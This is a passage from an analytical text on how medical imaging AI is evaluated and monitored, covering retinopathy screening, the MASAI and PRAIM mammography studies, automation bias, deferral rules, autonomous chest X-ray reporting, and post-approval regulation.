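| Counted as referrals to an eye doctor | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

Sensitivity falls below the 85% target if the ten people with retinopathy who got no result are counted as failures. But the clinic knows when it has no result and can act on that. Under the FDA's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics should retest or refer anyone without a result. If they refer all 33, the ten people with retinopathy reach an eye doctor and the other 23 make an unnecessary visit. The third row is the fairest description of the whole system, provided that patients go to their referrals. Some probably won't, since fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

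Another 40 people had no reference diagnosis. If the software had been wrong about every one of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Coverage can be much lower in other settings. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where staff did not widen pupils or retake rejected photographs. Staff could not obtain images from 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228, which left 555 (63%) with an answer. The patients with an answer were 46 years old on average, while the other two groups averaged over 60. Staff could not obtain images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Patients who were likely to need treatment therefore often got no answer, and a sensitivity computed only from the answered cases would not show this.

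### Interval cancers

In retinopathy screening, a better photograph can serve as the reference on the same day. Breast screening has no same-day reference for every woman, because doctors take a biopsy only when somebody suspects cancer. Researchers have to wait to find the cancers that screening did not detect. Those that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within about two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, are called interval cancers.

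About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Not all of them result from reading errors, since some tumours grow quickly and others do not show on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%), so even a perfect human reader would leave most interval cancers undetected.

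### The MASAI trial

The largest test of a staged arrangement in this field is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). These radiologists also used the software to help find suspicious areas.

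MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means that the researchers set out to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. They chose an acceptable margin of 20% in advance, so the entire confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.20. At the standard group's rate, 20% is about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
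|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert position paper that also reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. This is about the reduction expected from the design, because if a tenth of examinations score 10, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

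The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its goal, because the upper end of the confidence interval was just inside the margin. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Although the trial included 106,000 women, the comparison is based on only about 175 interval cancers.

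The statistically significant gain in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers detected at screening. Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Even a fall of 0.70, the favourable end of the confidence interval, would account for only half of the extra detections. The rest may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught, or tumours that would never have caused harm. The position paper favours the view that the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next round would be stronger evidence, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

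### A radiologist read every examination

MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist for low-scoring examinations. It did not test clearing images without a human, because at least one radiologist read every examination in both groups.

In MASAI, having one reader check the examinations that scored 1 to 9 probably mattered. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of an AI model on past examinations. The older version, 1.7, has the same version number as the software in MASAI, and it gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. A programme that automatically cleared every examination scoring 1 to 9 would have missed the other 12.9%. Version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5%, so an update can change how many cancers are left for the reader to find. A trial result strictly applies only to the version tested.

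Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a more favourable estimate from Norway. In a retrospective study of 30,724 examinations, triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers detected at screening. Going from two readers to one for every examination would cut reading by only half, so a 70% cut means that no human reads some examinations.

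### Automation bias

A radiologist who sees the software's output may miss its errors because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard grades of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers deliberately made 12 of these suggestions wrong.

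| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The harm in ordinary screening is probably smaller than in the experiment, where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, because a useful system would be wrong much less often.

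A reader study that tracked radiologists' eyes suggests that the bias begins before any conscious decision. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram was negative. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Telling them to think critically about the AI's answer would not help much if they never look at the tumour.

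The bias can also affect treatment after a correct reading. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes received misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, which would not have shown up if only the diagnoses had been checked.

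Not every study finds that people defer to the software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared AI and human first readers, each followed by a human second reader. The odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the AI had made that reading. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it raised too many false alarms for the second readers to correct. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss a few cancers the AI had correctly flagged.

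Triage may influence radiologists even without a specific suggestion. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting examinations by risk changes the prevalence of cancer in each reading list, which may subconsciously shift a radiologist's operating point. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and contain 87% of the detectable cancers, the remaining list has about one such cancer in 1,100 examinations, compared with one in 160 overall. Radiologists may also read examinations faster when they are tagged as normal. In the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the median reading time was 16 seconds with the tag and 30 seconds without it.

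### Choosing between the software and the clinician

Another approach is to decide for each image whether to use the software's answer or the clinician's. This extends Chow's rule by replacing its fixed loss for abstaining with the clinician's expected error. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system built on this idea.

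1. For past cases with a known outcome, collect the software's confidence score and the clinicians' decision.
2. Estimate how often the software and the clinicians are right at each score. Smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, because the sample contains few cancers.
3. Choose how heavily to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.
4. Defer to the clinicians at the scores where they do better.

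The method doesn't need access to the diagnostic software's internal workings, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial product. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on the records of 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
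| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC also reduced human reading by about two-thirds. The software was less accurate than the readers by both measures, but the combination did better than either alone because the software and the readers made different errors. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, however, CoDoC improved on both the clinicians and the software for only three of five commercial products. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly.

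RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which a Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested on 41,469 past mammography examinations. The AI decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The team set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI handled 38% of examinations alone, and cancer detection stayed almost the same (6.6 per 1,000 against 6.7). On the examinations where the AI was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. The published rates imply fewer than 80 cancers in that group, too few to show whether the difference is real.

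In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested rules, learned from examples, for deciding when an AI should defer to a radiologist. They used real radiologists' readings instead of the simulated help used in the work on conceptual safeguards. Up to ten radiologists had read each of 324 chest X-rays, with and without AI assistance. The classic rule, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third choice, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, compared with 92.3% when radiologists always saw the AI's output.

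This supports showing the AI's output selectively, but the size of the gain is puzzling because one of the best versions received only the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, and no information from the image. It was in effect a table listing whose answer to use for each of 14 findings. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists into one composite reader, so the experiment did not test deferring to a particular doctor. They repeated the comparison on two larger collections and again found an advantage, but they had to simulate both the AI and the assisted readings for those collections.

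All three experiments used readings made earlier, under other conditions. In practice, the deferred images would be harder and less familiar overall, and the doctors would know that the software had declined to answer.

### Counting a doctor as a safety layer

A safety case that multiplies the software's miss rate by the doctor's wrongly assumes that their errors are independent, the same mistake as assuming independent errors in two networks. Suppose that the software misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 29%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 2.9%. But if false reassurance from the software raises the radiologist's miss rate to 61%, as in the eye-tracking study, both would miss 6.1%, about twice as many. Images that are hard for both would raise the figure further.

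Designers can reduce the software's influence on radiologists by having them record a judgement before they see its output. CoDoC has a similar effect because it sends deferred images through the ordinary clinical process without showing the AI's answer. Neither approach helps when the tumour is hard for everyone to see. Both also leave the doctor with an unusual mix of images, which may affect how carefully they read them.

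MASAI is evidence that readers can work well with software even when its output influences them. Radiologists in the trial saw the AI's output, and the screening programme detected more cancers with fewer readings. False reassurance was presumably much rarer than in the reader studies, where researchers supplied it on purpose. For a safety case, the trial's measurement of people and software together is more useful than separate figures for each. However, it applies only to similar working conditions. Radiologists can take another minute over a mammogram, so their performance is a poor guide to that of a pilot who loses guidance just before touchdown.

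## Observation of deployed screening systems

A clinical trial measures a system over a fixed period, usually under close supervision. Hospitals then use the system for years on new patients and new scanners, often without checking its answers. One of the best-documented cases is mammography software from the Berlin company Vara, which German screening centres have used since 2019. In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for the software to report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them.

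### Two thresholds and a safety net

Vara's software estimates how suspicious each examination looks and sorts it into one of three groups. It tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and marks the most suspicious for a check called the safety net. Radiologists read the rest without the software's help. In German screening, Vara set the thresholds to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger the safety net for 1.5%.

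The safety net acts only after a radiologist has read the examination and found nothing suspicious. The software then displays a warning, outlines the area it classified as suspicious and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. This order should limit automation bias, because the radiologist has already formed an opinion. The "normal" tag lacks this protection because radiologists see it before they open the images.

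*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated this design on past examinations. The table gives the results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two centres that had supplied no training images.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
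| Software when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but it did better than radiologists on the examinations where it was confident. The combination would have cleared 63% of examinations automatically.

Two features of the simulation favour the software. It counted only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer missed by both the software and the original radiologists could not lower the score. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net warning, whereas in later use they accepted about half. Vara funded the work and employed four of the six researchers.

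### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of AI software in routine German screening. It covered 461,818 women at 12 centres between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination. If either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for further tests.

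In PRAIM, the 119 radiologists chose between Vara's viewer and an ordinary one for each examination they read, so women were not assigned to groups at random. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer, and in 59% of these examinations only one did.

This choice distorted the comparison. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious images, so the control group contained more of the difficult examinations. The researchers learned this while collecting data and had to change their analysis plan.

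They corrected for it with overlap weighting. For each pair of readers and each kind of tag, they estimated the probability p that the readers would use Vara's viewer. Each AI-supported examination then received a weight of 1 − p, and each control examination a weight of p. Suppose one pair used Vara's viewer for 90 of 100 examinations tagged "normal" and for 40 of 100 others. In each group, the "normal" examinations then have a total weight of 9 (90 × 0.1 and 10 × 0.9) and the others a total weight of 24 (40 × 0.6 and 60 × 0.4), so the weighted groups contain the same mix. Examinations by a pair that always used Vara's viewer have a weight of zero, so the result describes radiologists who used both viewers.

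| | AI-supported | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women called back per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women called back per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment doubled the gain in detection and turned a large increase in call-backs into a slight fall. The adjusted gain in detection had a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The researchers also analysed a placebo, a made-up intervention with no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But its interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the test could not rule out a bias larger than half of the reported gain.

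The adjustment also treats all examinations without a "normal" tag alike. If radiologists moved the most suspicious of these to the ordinary viewer, the AI-supported group would contain too few cancers, and the study would understate that group's detection and call-back rates. The gain in detection is therefore probably real, but the evidence that call-backs did not rise is weaker.

The safety net accounts for much of the gain. It displayed 2,233 warnings, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist could have flagged some of these cancers independently, so the researchers' claim that screening would have missed them without the safety net may be too strong.

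About 60% of the extra cancers found were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. PRAIM could not show how many of these women benefited from the diagnosis.

### Cancers among the examinations tagged "normal"

The software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them, about one in 5,800. These were 1.6% of all the cancers that screening found.

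Radiologists found fewer of these cancers in the AI-supported group (20 in 154,891 examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000) than in the control group (25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made some radiologists less attentive. They may also have switched to the ordinary viewer when they noticed something odd, which would have moved those cancers to the control group. With only 45 cases, chance could also explain much of the difference.

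The PRAIM researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and call-backs 15.0% lower.

This calculation can subtract only the cancers that radiologists found among those examinations. Any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear later as an interval cancer, which the researchers left to a follow-up of two to three years. The calculation is encouraging evidence for clearing examinations automatically, but it does not test that practice.

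### Certification without a reader

In October 2025, Vara announced a certificate for using its software as an independent second reader (Vara, 2025). In September 2026, it announced a certificate for "autonomous triage", under which at least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software does not clear (Vara, 2026). This certificate is in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four risk classes in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In an accompanying post, Vara's chief executive writes that screening programmes will not adopt autonomous triage immediately, because national guidelines would have to allow it first.

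Vara attributes the certification mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. According to the company, ATMON sets an operating point for each screening centre and tracks changes in mammography equipment, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and call-back rates. It acts as a runtime monitor for the whole centre. If any signal leaves its limits, ATMON returns the centre to the fallback, which is full reading by radiologists.

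The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested a different mode of use, in which two radiologists still read each examination, and that Vara has not named the notified body, the organisation that assessed the software for certification. The article wrongly says that Vara's figure of 461,818 women does not appear in the PRAIM paper. That figure is the number left after the researchers excluded 1,276 women with cancelled examinations or missing results.

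| What Vara says | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Its software improves cancer detection | PRAIM found a 17.6% gain, without random assignment |
| Its software can report clearly normal examinations alone | PRAIM calculated the effect, but radiologists read every examination |
| ATMON returns a centre to full reading when signals leave their limits | Vara's announcements give no limits, false-alarm rates or detection delays |
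| It has monitored every case for seven years | Vara's announcements give no results from this monitoring |

The notified body may have seen much more evidence than this. Screening programmes deciding whether to adopt the software should ask for the same evidence, especially on how quickly ATMON has detected past problems.

### What daily signals can detect

A separate operating point for each centre is useful because a different scanner can change every score. For example, the network might give slightly lower suspicion scores to all images from a new machine. An unchanged threshold would then clear more examinations, including more with cancer.

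The share of examinations tagged "normal" can reveal such a change quickly. The median centre in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month, or roughly 100 each working day. If the software tags 57% of examinations as normal on average, random variation will usually keep the daily share between 42% and 72%. A weekly average varies less, so a shift of about seven percentage points would stand out.

But such a shift may be harmless, for example if more healthy women attended. The cancer detection rate is closer to what matters, but the median centre finds only about 12 cancers a month. To have an 80% chance of noticing a 10% fall in detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the centre would need enough examinations to expect about 600 cancers, which would take about four years.

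Pooling data from several centres shortens the time needed to accumulate cancer cases. Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, in which 600 cancers would be expected in under two weeks. But national totals would hide a fault that affected only one centre or one kind of scanner.

### How large an audit would have to be

When software wrongly clears a mammogram, nobody has a reason to look again until the woman develops symptoms or attends the next screening round. Researchers then have to match cancer registrations with old examinations to find the error. The MASAI trial, for instance, published its interval cancer results about three years after it finished recruiting.

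A programme can learn sooner if radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared examinations. The table shows how many they would have to read if they found cancers at the PRAIM rate of one in 5,800.

| Purpose of the audit | Cleared examinations to re-read |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, if the sample contains no cancers | 3,000 |
| Find one cancer on average | 5,800 |
| Have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled | 53,000 |
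| Estimate the rate to within 50% either way | 90,000 |

The smallest audit gives little reassurance. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would be almost six times the rate in PRAIM and would mean the software was clearing nearly a tenth of detectable cancers. Yet the median centre would clear only about 1,100 examinations a month. If it re-read a tenth of them, it would need nearly 40 years to notice a doubling, while a national programme could notice one within months.

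Auditors can improve on simple random sampling by taking more examinations with scores just below the threshold, where missed cancers are probably most common, and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They should also mix the audited examinations with ordinary ones, because a radiologist who knows that the software has cleared a whole list may read it less carefully. Even careful re-reading misses cancers that are hard for everyone to see, so auditors still need to count interval cancers.

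Retinal screening is easier to audit because serious disease is more common and an expert can often recognise it in the same photograph. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom a Google system had screened. The system's sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0%. It graded all the cases it missed as moderate, so none of these patients was told they were healthy. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an English evaluation in which people reviewed a random 10% of the examinations the software had judged negative.

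### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Chest X-ray software reached this stage four years before mammography. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a Class IIb certificate in 2022 for reporting X-rays with no abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* repeats the company's statement that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors.

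In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues, an independent Danish team, tested an AI product on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals. They do not name the product in their summary, but Morton (2023), in *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, identifies it as ChestLink. The software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays in their original reports.

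These results support the company's figure for sensitivity, but the benefit was small. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong. This proportion is high because 72% of these hospital patients had an abnormality. In mammography screening, fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so software can clear more than half of the examinations and rarely be wrong.

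The same Danish group later tested another product at three thresholds. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, it cleared 24.5% of unremarkable X-rays when it missed 0.1% of remarkable ones, and 52.7% when it missed 2%. The kind of error also matters. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray* reports that, when the software and the radiologists were about equally sensitive, the software made twice as many critical misses (2.2% against 1.1%). Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's symptoms into account. Software that reports X-rays without a radiologist should therefore be more sensitive than the radiologist it replaces.

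*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical use. The evidence it reviewed is weaker than this conclusion implies. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the share of X-rays cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The software that cleared 99.8% missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

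The strongest result came from the reviewers' own study of 575,549 preventive X-rays in Russia, for which they list no false alarms. By their figures, 45% of these people would have had abnormal X-rays, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. Most likely, the calculation counted every X-ray sent to a radiologist as truly abnormal, which would make the specificity of 100% meaningless. A more informative study covered 1.3 million X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates. The software cleared 71.5% of them and missed 749 of 19,632 abnormal ones (3.8%).

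Autonomous reporting is still illegal in some countries that use AI widely. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that British radiation rules require a person to sign each report. They also warn that hospitals, which usually find errors by comparing radiologists' readings, cannot do so once radiologists stop reading the images. They propose random re-reading as a replacement.

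### Retinal photographs that the software refuses

Field experience with abstention comes mainly from retinal screening. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand using a Google system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of them taken in poor light by nurses who were screening dozens of patients an hour.

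The fallback was a visit to a specialist on another day, which was hard for patients who could not easily travel or take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs that they thought showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. Slow internet connections added to the delays. The quality check may well have prevented wrong answers, but its designers had set it for better photographs than these clinics could produce.

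*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study, included 7,651 patients. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Staff referred 31.5% of the patients because of disease, unusable images or poor eyesight.

High rejection rates are still a problem, as the German results for IDx-DR described earlier also show. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested the same system on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, again without widening their pupils. It rejected the images of 438 patients, and another 133 lacked the necessary photographs, so only 67% received an answer.

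Of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, IDx-DR detected 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. Its sensitivity was 90.2% among those with a result and 52.7% among all 313. Referring everyone without a result can make the system safe, since 94% of those with the disease would then reach an eye doctor. But the centre would have to refer 900 patients in total, more than half of those screened, which would remove much of the saving in doctors' time.

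Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which gives a score even for poor images. At the manufacturer's threshold, its sensitivity was 70.4%. A lower threshold raised this to 93.6% but reduced specificity from 94% to 69%. They chose the lower threshold and measured its performance on the same patients, so it is likely to perform somewhat worse on new patients.

Software can also reject too few images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Indian researchers tested a system on 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them clouded by cataracts. The software rejected only four. A clinic manager who looked only at rejection rates would prefer this system to the one in Thailand, even though it reported on eyes that the human graders could not assess.

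### New scanners and new software

The clearest measurement of drift comes from Scotland, where Clarisse de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial mammography system on three years of past examinations from a regional screening programme (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). With the manufacturer's threshold, the software would have called back 48% of women, compared with the programme's actual rate of 5%. Adjusting the threshold to the region reduced the software's rate to 13%.

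During those three years, the programme also upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The share of women whom the AI flagged roughly tripled, although the women and the AI system were the same as before. De Vries and colleagues had to set a separate threshold for each version of the software. A sudden rise would be easy to notice in daily figures. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because its first visible effect would be a lower workload, which staff would welcome.

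*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system in England. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system was more sensitive than the first human reader. When the researchers connected it to 12 working sites and ran it on 9,266 new cases, the images had shifted enough to require a new threshold. The system's output did not affect care during this test, so the researchers found the problem without harming patients. Other hospitals could run the same kind of silent trial before switching on a system or replacing a scanner.

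### What the rules require after approval

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on their devices throughout their use. For a Class IIb device, they must update a safety report at least once a year. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, as well as any significant increase in less serious ones. The AI Act will add duties on human oversight, but The Next Web reports that legislators have postponed these for medical devices until August 2028.

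In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices, but it does not routinely require manufacturers to measure the accuracy of a cleared device in use.

Incident reports are a poor way to find missed diagnoses because a broken scanner is obvious to its operator, but a cancer that the software missed looks like any other interval cancer. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues found only 943 adverse-event reports for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all of the reports. The scarcity of reports for the other devices does not show that they made no harmful errors.

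Product recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device, provide somewhat better evidence. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the recalled devices had often reached the market without clinical testing. But recalls depend on somebody noticing a fault, so they are better evidence of sudden failures than of gradual drift.

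Software updates are harder to regulate, because the product in use may soon differ from the one that was approved. Over the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models three times, so the study's results are an average over several versions. In the EU, a notified body must review substantial changes before a manufacturer introduces them.

In 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

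- a description of the planned changes, such as new thresholds for new scanners;
- a protocol for making and testing each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the risks and how the manufacturer will control them.

If a change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can introduce it without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes a developer specifies at the first assessment.

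These plans suit image classifiers well, because a delay in correcting a threshold can also harm patients, but the evidence for each change is difficult to collect. Testing a new threshold on 200 cancers imaged with a new scanner would require about 32,000 screening examinations, or 16 months at the median German centre. A workable plan would therefore pool examinations from centres that use the same scanner, and radiologists would keep reading every examination from that scanner until the results are in.
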